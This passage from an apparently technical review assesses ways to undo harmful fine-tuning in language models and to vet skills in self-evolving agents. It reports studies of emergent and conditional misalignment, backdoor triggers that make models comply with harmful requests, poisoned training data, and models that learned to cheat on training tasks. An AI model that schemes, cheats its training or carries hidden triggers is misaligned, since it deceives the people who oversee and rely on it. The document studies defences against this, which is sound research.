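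$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If unlearning lowered a weight in the original model from 2.0 to 1.7, and fine-tuning separately raised it to 2.5, subtracting the same 0.3 from the fine-tuned weight gives 2.2. This should work if the part of the model that the update acts on hasn't changed too much during fine-tuning.

It also helps if the update disturbs little else, which is the purpose of K-FADE. Gradient ascent changes each weight according to how much this hurts performance on the forget set. K-FADE also takes into account how much the change would alter the model's answers on the retain set:

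$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

Gradient ascent moves the weights in the direction of $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$, with step size $\eta$. The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the answers on the retain set are to changes in the weights. A small change $\delta$ alters those answers by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and changing either has the same effect on the unwanted skill, but the retain set is 100 times more sensitive to the first. Gradient ascent would change both equally. K-FADE changes the second weight 100 times as much as the first, which disturbs the retain set about 25 times less for the same effect on the unwanted skill. A real model has too many weights to store $G$ in full, so K-FADE uses an approximation that treats each layer separately.

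K-FADE did not make the removal permanent. When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned treated models for 200 steps of eight text sequences each, nearly all of the removed knowledge returned. For RMU and ELM, even training on Wikipedia articles restored the original score. K-FADE held up best against the Wikipedia articles, but not against harmless papers from the same scientific field.

Adding the update to the fine-tuned models partly suppressed the knowledge again. It had some effect even after fine-tuning on the forget set itself. K-FADE's update worked better than those from RMU and ELM. The experiment measured only the removed knowledge, so it is unclear how much of what the models had gained from fine-tuning would remain after adding the update.

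A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on the company's servers could add the update after every round of training, with almost no extra computation. It couldn't do this for copies that people have already downloaded. The update also wouldn't fit a model that learned the skill from the original's outputs but has a different architecture, because its weights don't correspond to the original's.

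## Does removing a harmful skill undo the wider changes it made in the model?

Harmful training can change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the skill it learned. Some changes are easy to reverse. Training on a single well-chosen example can make a model refuse dangerous requests again, but a similar repair recovered very little of a model's lost general knowledge. Bad behaviour can also return when a question resembles the harmful training data. Retraining without that data can fail if the developers have found only part of it.

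### Two kinds of wider change

After Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, the closest thing inside a model to a derived skill. In the usual test, the model answers eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and another model judges the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompt was reminiscent of coding.

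Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, but this seems to be a different problem from emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, gave emergently misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. The models mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Most of the evidence that repair is easy concerns refusals, and a repair that restores refusals may do nothing about emergent misalignment.

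### How few examples restore refusals

Even harmless training can weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on ordinary instructions. Before this training, one version of Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe answers to the harmful test requests. It gave unsafe answers 85.7% of the time after training on 100 examples and 74.8% of the time after 5,000. Training on 10 examples of refusals then brought the rate back to 0% in the first case, and 50 examples did so in the second.

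In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models trained on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then trained each model ten times on a single example, in which an assistant declines to help someone bypass security checks. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one safety example | Recovered share |
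|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 110% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 102% |

The recovered shares exceed 100% because the repaired models complied with harmful requests less often than the originals, so the repair did not simply return them to their earlier state. It did little harm to wanted skills. When the harmful examples were part of a larger set that taught database queries, Llama's score on the queries fell only from 97.3 to 97.1 after the repair. But the result depends on which example is used for the repair. An older Llama model repaired with a refusal about malware still complied with 16.4% of harmful requests.

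So little training is probably enough because the damaged models can still recognise harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues copied the original model's final-layer activations into the damaged model as it began its answer, this restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. Making the damaged model start its answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9%, without changing the weights. The repair may only have to make the model again refuse requests it already recognises as harmful.

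Restoring the same model's refusals repaired little of the other damage from fine-tuning. The 5,000 ordinary examples had lowered its MMLU score from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the repair raised it by only 2.1 points, recovering 6% of the loss. The repair also recovered 6% of the loss on a set of easy science questions and 17% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Guo and colleagues describe benchmark performance as broadly stable during the repair. Most of these scores were stable, but at a much lower level than before the fine-tuning.

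### Cutting part of the update out of the weights

Someone who has kept the original model can also repair the weights directly. Let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning made to one matrix of weights. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each pattern responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and changes the output along one direction $u_i$. The pattern's strength is $s_i$, and the strongest pattern comes first.

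In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples mixed with 50 to 800 harmless ones. Across nine runs, the trained model refused 0–1% of harmful requests. When they removed the four strongest patterns from each update and kept the rest, it refused 91–99% of them, and it refused no more harmless requests than the original model did.

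In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) instead try to repair abilities that models lost while learning something useful. They assume that the strong patterns carry the new skill and the weak ones are mostly noise, which training has no reason to remove. For a square matrix, their method deletes every pattern weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength.

Suppose an update consists of seven patterns with strengths 9, 6, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The median is 1, so Abro and Tahir's method would keep the first two patterns and delete the other five. In some experiments, Lee and colleagues removed only the two strongest patterns, which here are the two that Abro and Tahir's method would keep.

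Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models on seven harmless tasks and tested each result on nine benchmarks. Of the 126 combinations, 30 showed a loss of at least three points. On average, the repair recovered 80.9% of these losses. It also kept 97.3% of the accuracy on the new tasks and 73.1% of the improvements on other benchmarks. In the worst case, training on medical questions reduced a model's score on school maths from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered 88% of that loss. A simpler method, averaging the old and new weights, recovered nearly as much of the damage (76.3%) but kept only 55.8% of the improvements.

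The method also helped restore refusals of harmful requests, although it used no safety data. Of the six fine-tuned models checked, four had become less likely to refuse such requests, and the method recovered between 59% and 100% of that loss.

Both approaches can work because the unwanted part of the update differed between the two cases. The strongest patterns in the update made the model stop refusing in one case and encoded a useful skill in the other. Abro and Tahir's method would probably repair some side effects in a model trained on a harmful skill but leave the skill in place.

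Harmful training is harder to separate from useful training when one update contains both. In another nine runs, 5% to 35% of the training examples were harmful, and Lee and colleagues removed the fewest patterns needed to restore refusals. The model kept 98% of its gains from the harmless examples when measured by the probability it gave to the correct answers, but only 28% when measured by how closely its own answers matched the correct ones.

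Removing the strongest patterns also works less well after heavier training. In the basic experiment, removing two patterns restored refusals to 99% of their original rate. This fell to 74% when the harmful training changed more parts of the model, and to 35% when it also ran for eight passes through the data rather than three. Both changes were ordinary training choices. Lee and colleagues show that someone who knows about the repair can also design training that defeats it.

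An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that there may be no single part of the model to protect. Copying the original model's activations into the damaged Llama model at layer 15 restored most refusals. They then froze layers 0 to 17, so that training couldn't change them, and repeated the harmful training. The model still stopped refusing, and copying activations now worked only from about layer 27. A successful repair at one layer therefore doesn't prove that the damage has to be there.

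### Conditional misalignment

A model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data, which Dubiński and colleagues call *conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and on good answers to ordinary questions, either mixed together or one after the other. They then asked the eight usual questions with and without an instruction to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data. The table shows the rates of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs.

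| Training | Model | Usual questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good answers | GPT-4o | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

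There is strong evidence that mixed training can hide misalignment. A model trained on data that is 90% insecure code can look almost perfectly safe in the usual test. A topic can also trigger the misalignment. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

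The last row of the table comes closest to repairing a model that has already learned a harmful skill, and it shows a much smaller effect. The 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), concentrated in two of the questions. The model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same instruction. If the rate before the repair was similar, training on good answers removed about 98% of the misaligned answers even when the cue was present. The remaining misalignment is probably real, since GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers and the result held up with other good examples and with another model. But it doesn't show that later training merely hides most of the misalignment.

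Later training can leave much more of the wider changes in place. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training with chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the models worked as agents. One likely reason is that the safety training hardly covered agent tasks.

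Dubiński and colleagues suggest that harmful training teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency tied to features of the training data. Training on good conversations would weaken the general tendency, but it may have little effect on the tendency tied to those features if the conversations look nothing like the harmful data. If this is right, repair data should include examples of good behaviour in the setting where the model learned the harmful skill.

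It can be hard to guess which cues to test. Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1, and 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the test questions included an added note about preparing class materials.

Another case involved 90 training answers that matched Hitler's biography. The researchers added an instruction to every training example telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, hoping to stop the Hitler persona from appearing elsewhere. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when given the instruction, and rarely or never did without it. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, though the share varied a lot between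 training runs.

### The effect of response length

Some repairs may look better than they are because the good and bad training answers differ in style. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned. They then trained it on safe answers to the same questions, and 40 examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment. The misalignment didn't return when they trained the model on the risky advice again.

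In this apparently fast and lasting repair, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again, so the lasting protection was probably due to answer length. It's less clear how much length contributed to the speed of the repair. According to the abstract, rapid realignment also largely disappeared when the lengths were matched, but the caption of the relevant graph describes realignment soon after the change, and the paper gives no exact rates for this comparison.

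One possible explanation is that the model had learned to give safe advice in long answers and risky advice in short ones. If the test questions mostly led to long answers, more training on short risky answers would hardly affect the score. The model would then be conditionally misaligned, with answer length as a cue, like the Python format. Rao and colleagues didn't test this, but asking the same model for short and long answers would.

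Length could also matter for repairs that train on one or a few refusals, because a refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer. The repaired models still did well on ordinary tasks, so they hadn't just learned to be brief. A good control would be training on an equally short reply that isn't a refusal.

Conditional misalignment is a more serious concern for these repairs, since a model that refuses ordinary harmful requests might still comply when a cue is present. Zhang and colleagues tested this by planting a trigger that made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests containing it. Their single safety example didn't include the trigger, but it reduced compliance with triggered requests from 92.7% to 0% for Llama, from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen and from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral. All three models ended below their original rates.

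This is good evidence that a repair can work on a trigger it never included. The repair may have worked so well because refusing is the exact opposite of what the trigger made the model do. Ordinary conversations are less directly opposed to writing insecure code. The experiment tested only refusals, so we don't know whether one example could remove emergent misalignment.

Looking inside the model doesn't yet provide a better test. Earlier work reported a sharp turn in the weights when emergent misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues found such turns in only some training phases, and the turns didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour.

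### When developers know only part of the harmful data

Suppose a developer discovers that some of a model's training data is bad, but can't find all of it. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, introduced a name for the problem of repairing a model in this situation, *corrective unlearning*. Let $S_m$ be all the bad examples and $S_f$ those that the developer has found. The identified fraction is

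$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

Retraining without $S_f$ gives the best possible result if $\alpha = 1$, but if $\alpha$ is smaller, the retrained model still learns from the undetected bad examples. A repair succeeds if it corrects the model on the affected inputs without making it worse on others. A better method can do this with a smaller $\alpha$.

Goel and colleagues tested this with image classifiers and two kinds of bad data. In the first, they added a small white pattern to some training images and gave those images the same wrong label, so the model learned to assign this label to any image with the pattern. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. With 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining failed to remove the harm even when the developer had found 80% of the bad examples.

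The manipulated examples that a developer misses can be enough to teach the model the same mistake again. One of Goel and colleagues' data sets has 50,000 training images, so manipulating 1% of them affects 500. If the developer finds and removes 400 of those, 100 remain, or about 0.2% of the data. Goel and colleagues saw similar results when they manipulated only 0.2% of the data to begin with.

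Developers could use the known bad examples to search for the rest, but this is hard if they have few examples and the manipulation is subtle. They could also change the trained model instead of retraining it. Selective Synaptic Dampening does this by shrinking the weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the effect of the white pattern when only 10% of the bad examples were known, but made the model noticeably less accurate overall. It failed completely on the swapped labels, perhaps because the model uses many of the same weights to recognise cats and dogs correctly.

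Experiments from 2026 suggest that language models can be just as sensitive to a few missed examples. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 95 harmless examples and five harmful ones, its refusal rate fell from 92–96% to 0–10%. A developer who removed 95 of 100 harmful examples and retrained could still get a model that hardly refuses anything. Other models needed more harmful examples before they stopped refusing.

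Freezing part of the model during the new training may help when few harmful examples are left. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the model trained on five harmful examples still refused 74–92% of harmful requests and learned the harmless task, but with 15 harmful examples out of 100, it refused only 8–14%. A developer who can't find every harmful example might therefore succeed by removing most of them and freezing part of the model, although it's hard to know in advance how many are left.

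To use the one-example repair, the developer only has to know which behaviour is wrong and have an example of the right one, without finding any of the harmful data. That is realistic for refusals, but harder for a model that misbehaves only in response to an unknown cue.

If a developer misses some of the bad data, what remains can preserve the flaw, just as a harmful skill's descendants can after the skill is deleted from a skill pool. But the missed examples are usually not descendants of the ones the developer found. They may all come from the same attacker or careless labeller, so a record of who supplied each example might link them, but a record of which example came from which wouldn't. In Ding and colleagues' robot experiments, however, some of the remaining data were descendants, because the old model had produced them.

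Incomplete removal also leaves different amounts of harm in a trained model and a skill pool. Training on 100 flawed images can give a model nearly the same mistake as training on 500, so removing 80% of the 500 may recover almost nothing. In a skill pool, deleting four out of five flawed descendants should help on any task where the agent would have used one of those four, unless it uses the fifth instead.

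If all the bad training examples are known, retraining the model without them is the ideal outcome in corrective unlearning, but deleting a harmful skill and everything derived from it can also remove sound skills. If some bad examples remain unknown, a developer can sometimes still correct the model's behaviour, because all the training examples affect the same weights, whereas a skill pool stores each skill separately.

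## Do checks before a skill is stored work better than removal afterwards?

Agents that test new skills before storing them have ended up performing much better than agents that store every skill. But nobody has compared them with an agent that applies the same tests later, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from testing early. In another experiment, an agent stored skills without first trying them on tasks, removed many of them later, and still more than doubled its success rate.

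### How Verifier-as-Gatekeeper works

An *admission check* is a test that a new skill must pass before the agent may use it. Shang and colleagues combined four of them in a system called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper. They tested it with the same agent and 50 learning tasks as in their experiment without checks. A new skill starts hidden from the agent and goes through these steps.

1. *Format.* A program confirms that the skill has all its required fields, such as a name and a condition for when it applies.
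2. *Replay.* The agent attempts 14 held-out tasks with and without the new skill. The skill passes if the success rate doesn't fall.
3. *Review.* A language model reads the skill once and rejects it if it contains invented facts, contradicts a stored skill or recommends something unsafe.
4. *Joint selection.* From the skills that have passed, at most 15 per round, the system builds up a set one skill at a time. It always adds the one that most improves the agent's score on the 14 tasks, averaged over three runs, and stops when no remaining skill improves it.

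The last step can catch skills that do harm only when used together, such as the office agent's two currency converters. With the scores from that example, it would keep one converter and the skill for grouping invoices, which is the best combination. Rejected skills also stay out of the agent's context when it writes new ones, so it can't copy their flaws into later skills.

The checked agent's score rose in every round, from 52% with five skills to 72% with 37. The unchecked agent was slightly ahead in round two and level in round three, but ended at 50% with 179 skills. The final gap is 11 tasks out of 50, which is probably too large to be run-to-run variation, although each version of the loop ran only once. The number of skills can't fully explain the gap, because the unchecked agent solved only 48% of the tasks after its first round, when it had 35 skills, about as many as the checked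 agent had at the end.

Shang and colleagues then repeated the five rounds with one check missing each time.

| Missing check | Final score | Change | Skills in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – | 37 |
| Format | 70% | −2 | 37 |
| Review | 68% | −4 | 40 |
| Joint selection | 64% | −8 | 58 |
| Replay | 62% | −10 | 45 |

The two checks that run the agent on tasks seem to matter most. Dropping each of the other two checks separately lost one and two tasks, which could easily be noise. Review by a model may matter more elsewhere. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), performance was 11.5 points lower when new skills had to run correctly but didn't have to pass a review, because plausible but uninformative skills were accepted.

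The replay is a coarse test because it has only fourteen tasks. Suppose the agent solves four of them half the time and always gets the same result on the other ten. With one run of each task, a skill with no effect would fail the replay 36% of the time, and a skill that made the agent always fail one of those four tasks would pass half the time.

Joint selection is also less strict than it sounds. Fourteen tasks with three runs each give 42 attempts, and every added skill has to produce at least one more success. An agent that starts at about 46% fails about 23 attempts, so it could add at most about 23 skills, yet the pool grew to 37. Either the system didn't test new skills together with those from earlier rounds, or it remeasured the old pool each round, which gives useless skills more chances to be added by luck.

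### Is prevention necessary?

Shang and colleagues call checking before storage a "structural necessity". Their results don't support such a strong claim.

The main scores come from the same 50 tasks the agent used to write its skills. On 25 tasks it had never learned from, the checked pool raised the score from 32% to 44%, less than half of the 26-point gain on the original 50. The same skills raised the scores of four other models by 8 to 16 points, so they are useful beyond the model that wrote them. But each of the five models solved only two to four more tasks, and all were tested on the same 25.

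This test also had no unchecked pool for comparison. After deleting the harmful sources, Shang and colleagues ran the damaged pool on at least the git tasks, but they don't give its overall score.

The only direct comparison on new tasks comes from InterCode, a set of 200 short shell tasks. Even the unchecked pool had beaten the hand-written skills on these tasks. The agent solved 69.0% of them with the checked pool and 65.5% with the unchecked one, a difference of seven tasks that could be due to chance.

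The experiment also doesn't separate timing from selection, which is an even bigger gap in the evidence. The deletion experiment removed eight sources, with or without their descendants. If the checked agent wrote about as many skills as the unchecked one, the checks kept out about 140 skills, chosen by a different standard. A fair comparison would put the finished pool of 179 skills through the same four checks. If the result scored about 72%, the only harm from waiting would have been the tasks that the agent failed in the meantime. If it scored lower, the difference would show how much early checks add, perhaps because an agent writes better skills when it works with a sound pool. The replays for this test would take about 2,500 runs, roughly as many as checking each skill when the agent writes it.

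### Twelve runs on software repositories

A larger experiment did not test agents on the tasks they had learned from. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization*, had three models learn from streams of about 1,000 programming tasks in each of four software projects. After some tasks, the agent proposed an update of up to three skills and three general principles. It stored the update only if it raised the agent's success rate on 50 separate validation tasks by at least two points. The researchers measured the results on another 100 tasks.

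| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain at the end | 14.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Average gain at the peak | 16.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Average fall from the peak | 1.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Skills and principles stored, all runs | 396 | 4,446 |

The checked agent finished ahead of the unchecked one in all 12 combinations of model and project, which is much stronger evidence than a single run. Storing everything doesn't always make an agent worse, since only four of the 12 unchecked agents ended below where they had started.

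Restoring the best version of each unchecked agent would recover 6.1 of the 14.0 points by which unchecked agents trail checked ones at the end. The unchecked agents never had the other 7.9 points, which supports the view that checks do more than prevent a decline. However, Li and colleagues didn't test an agent that stores every skill and then removes some by the same standard, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from checking before storage and how much from selecting skills at all.

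The check rejected most updates. In the runs for which the paper gives counts, an average of 4.75 out of 61.5 passed. The average proposed update lowered the success rate on the validation tasks by 0.6 points. This figure may slightly overstate the harm, because a skill pool that scored well by luck kept that score as the baseline until the next accepted update. Still, most of the proposed updates were apparently not worth storing.

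The number of validation tasks also seems to matter. For one model and project, final success was 80.0% without a check, 85.0% with 10 validation tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50. Shang and colleagues used 14 tasks, near the low end of that range.

### Removing skills while the agent keeps learning

The best-known case for ongoing removal is *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They chose 100 short Python tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 didn't solve reliably, and used 60 for learning and 40 for testing. In each of 100 rounds, their system looked for groups of at least three failures with the same pattern and wrote at most two new skills to prevent them. For every task, the model chose one skill or none from a shortlist.

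The system removes skills in two ways. It calculates a score for each skill from the tasks on which the agent used it:

$$\hat{c}(s) = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{uses}}$$

It retires a skill after at least 100 uses if the skill's score is −0.10 or lower. It also limits the pool to 50 skills and evicts the lowest-scoring skill when a new one would exceed the limit.

The success rate on the test tasks rose from 25.8% at the start to an average of 58.4% over the last ten rounds. The next table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues changed parts of the system. Gains are measured from the first ten rounds to the last ten and averaged over three runs.

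| Version | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Standard system | 32.8 |
| Limit of 100 skills instead of 50 | 31.7 |
| No guide on how to write skills | 18.7 |
| Always using the best-matching skill | 7.7 |
| Writing skills but never using them | 0.2 |
| Retiring skills after 20 uses at a score of 0 or lower | −1.9 |

The guide on writing skills and the option to use no skill both made a large difference. Doubling the limit hardly changed the average gain but made it much less consistent between runs. Two versions without the filters for duplicate skills did slightly better than the standard system.

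No version kept every skill, so the experiment doesn't show how much removal contributed. It does show that an agent can improve a lot over 100 rounds without replaying each new skill before storage. Having only one skill per task may have made this easier, because two skills can't conflict.

The retirement rule is also flawed because its score, which Zhang and colleagues call a skill's contribution, doesn't compare the agent's success with and without the skill. A score of −0.10 means only that the agent succeeded 45% of the time. The system would therefore retire a skill that raised success from 26% to 44% on hard tasks, but keep one that lowered it from 90% to 70% on easy tasks.

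This may explain why the harsher rule in the last row left only two skills in the pool. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in a sample of only 20 uses, which probably contributed. But to pass the rule, a skill also had to succeed in more than half of its uses, and the model's success rate started at 30%, so many useful skills would have failed even with unlimited data.

The 100-use rule can't have removed all 89 of the skills deleted in the standard system. The agent made about 10,000 attempts per run and used a skill on roughly 73% of them, or about 7,300. That is too few for 89 skills to have reached 100 uses each, especially as the 50 surviving skills accounted for some of those uses. The limit on the pool probably removed many of the rest. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a hard limit evicts the lowest-ranked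 skills even when there is little evidence against them. It proposes protecting new skills at first and deleting a skill as harmful only when the upper confidence bound on its usefulness is below zero.

Ren, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of later maintenance more directly in *FlowEvo*. Their agent compares its results on similar tasks with and without a skill, and stops using the skill if it keeps doing worse with it. Adding this maintenance raised success on 134 simulated household tasks from 80.6% to 85.6%. The improvement is uncertain because the three runs with maintenance had a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

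They also tried admitting skills less strictly. Allowing skills from failed attempts lowered success by only 1.5 points, and reversing 20% of the pass and fail labels lowered it by 1.7. Neither loss was statistically significant. Ren and colleagues think later comparisons made up for the weaker check. This is plausible, but their other admission checks remained in place and may also have helped.

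### Revising stored skills

Deletion may be too crude if a skill is mostly sound. *SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) runs leave-one-out tests on the skills the agent used, then decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove each one. It combines these decisions into several possible new skill pools and tests them on separate tasks. It can also leave the pool unchanged.

| Allowed changes | Household tasks solved | Shopping tasks solved |
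|---|---|---|
| Add | 47.0% | 26.4% |
| Add and remove | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Add and rewrite | 53.5% | 37.6% |
| Add, rewrite and remove | 59.0% | 38.4% |

Rewriting helped more than removal on both sets of tasks, and using both worked best. Hu and colleagues explain that most of the skills they flagged were worth saving. The first row may not be a fair comparison, because its results are identical to those the paper gives for Voyager and may describe that system rather than SkillBrew without rewriting and removal.

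*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent use new skills immediately and revises them later. Each skill eventually gets criteria, which are observable signs that the agent is following it properly. The criteria may be too loose if an attempt meets them but fails, or too strict if an attempt succeeds without meeting them. For example, the criteria for a skill meant to stop the agent from repeating itself treated two identical actions in a row as a loop. After a successful attempt contained such a pair, the system raised the threshold to three.

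The system checks every revision against stored attempts and rejects it if the criteria become worse at predicting success. Without this check, it accepted 46 revisions and the agent solved 75.0% of household tasks. With the check, it accepted 10 and the agent solved 95.3%. An agent that only added skills solved 68.8%, compared with 73.4% for one whose skill pool never changed. That difference is probably three tasks, since the percentages are consistent with a test of 64 tasks.

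Ma and colleagues also trained the model's weights while the skill pool changed, and most of the improvement did not come from the pool itself. When they swapped only the pool in the final model, it solved 89.0% of tasks with the original skills and 95.3% with the revised ones. The pool therefore accounts for about 6 of the 22 points between the full system and the one with an unchanging pool. The system also cannot delete a skill. If a skill's basic strategy is wrong, the system can only restrict when the agent uses that skill.

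### What each approach costs

Early checks require extra runs, while removal lets a bad skill do harm until there is enough evidence against it.

| System | Evidence for a decision | Extra runs | Uses of a bad skill before it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | 14 held-out tasks | At least 14 per skill | None if the checks catch it |
| Li and colleagues | 50 held-out tasks, three attempts each | 150 to 300 per update | None if the check catches it |
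| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary use | None | 100, or fewer if the pool is full |
| Ren and colleagues | Similar tasks with and without the skill | Few | 14 in one case |

Shang and colleagues say their checks take little compute because the replay needs no LLM calls. But the agent in the replay is an LLM, and it uses close to a million tokens per task. Replaying 179 skills on 14 tasks would take over two billion tokens. The smaller pool saves about 250,000 tokens per attempt by the fifth round, so the agent would need around 9,000 later attempts to save as many tokens as the replay would use. Li and colleagues' runs took 122.1 hours on average with the check and 50.6 hours without it.

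Reliable checks may need even more tests. In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) use results from SkillsBench to estimate that a public skill registry would need 56 test tasks to confirm a typical helpful skill, or 135 if it also limits the share of useless skills among those it admits. SkillsBench provides only 18 tasks per skill. An agent with its own pool of skills could accept a lower standard if it can remove wrongly admitted skills later.

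Continuing removal adds fewer runs than checks before storage, but it still adds model calls. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, judging failures and writing skills raised the number of calls from 10,000 to about 14,500. If skills are retired only after 100 uses, one that lowers success by 10 points would cause about ten failures first. Faster removal causes fewer failures but relies on weaker evidence. Ren and colleagues' agent dropped a skill after succeeding on 2 of 14 tasks with it and 1 of 3 without it. If the skill had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur 46% of the time.

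Both approaches lose good skills. Li and colleagues' check accepts or rejects each update as a whole, so one bad skill can get several good ones rejected. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a small model wrote so many skills with faulty interfaces that too few passed the admission check to use on later maths problems. The model scored 10 points below an agent that stored its lessons as plain text.

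### Harms that each approach misses

A check before storage can only find problems that show up in its test tasks. If the office agent learned its month-first rule while all its files were American, the held-out tasks would be American too, and the rule would pass every check. Monitoring could catch the problem once the London files arrive. Similarly, a check before storage would miss a skill that stops working after a software update or conflicts with a skill the agent writes later, but monitoring could catch it.

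Repeated testing also gives a rejected skill more chances to pass, and a self-evolving agent can cause this by deriving the same bad rule again in each round. Chettupalli and Dingari simulated a test that should admit a useless skill at most 5% of the time. After 20 submissions, the skill had passed at least once in 42.4% of cases. Making the test stricter for each new version reduced the rate to 2.4%, but the system must be able to detect that a skill has been submitted before. *Selm* prevents a retired skill from returning under the same name, but this wouldn't stop a copy with a different name.

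Removal comes too late for actions that the agent can't reverse, such as payment reminders it has already sent. It also works poorly for skills that the agent rarely uses, because evidence against them builds up slowly. When a system retires one skill at a time, as Zhang and colleagues' does, the flaw can remain in skills derived from the retired one. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to repair or discard skills that depend on a deleted component. This works for recorded dependencies but can miss copied text.

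Some systems combine both approaches. In *EvoMoSkill* (2026), specialised skills must pass tests before the agent can use them, and the system then keeps testing them on a fixed set of tasks. If a skill's success rate stays well below its rate at admission, the system withdraws it but keeps the text as a draft for later revision. Using fixed tasks keeps the system from withdrawing a skill just because the agent's work has become harder. The tests would still miss the London date problem until somebody added a London file to them.
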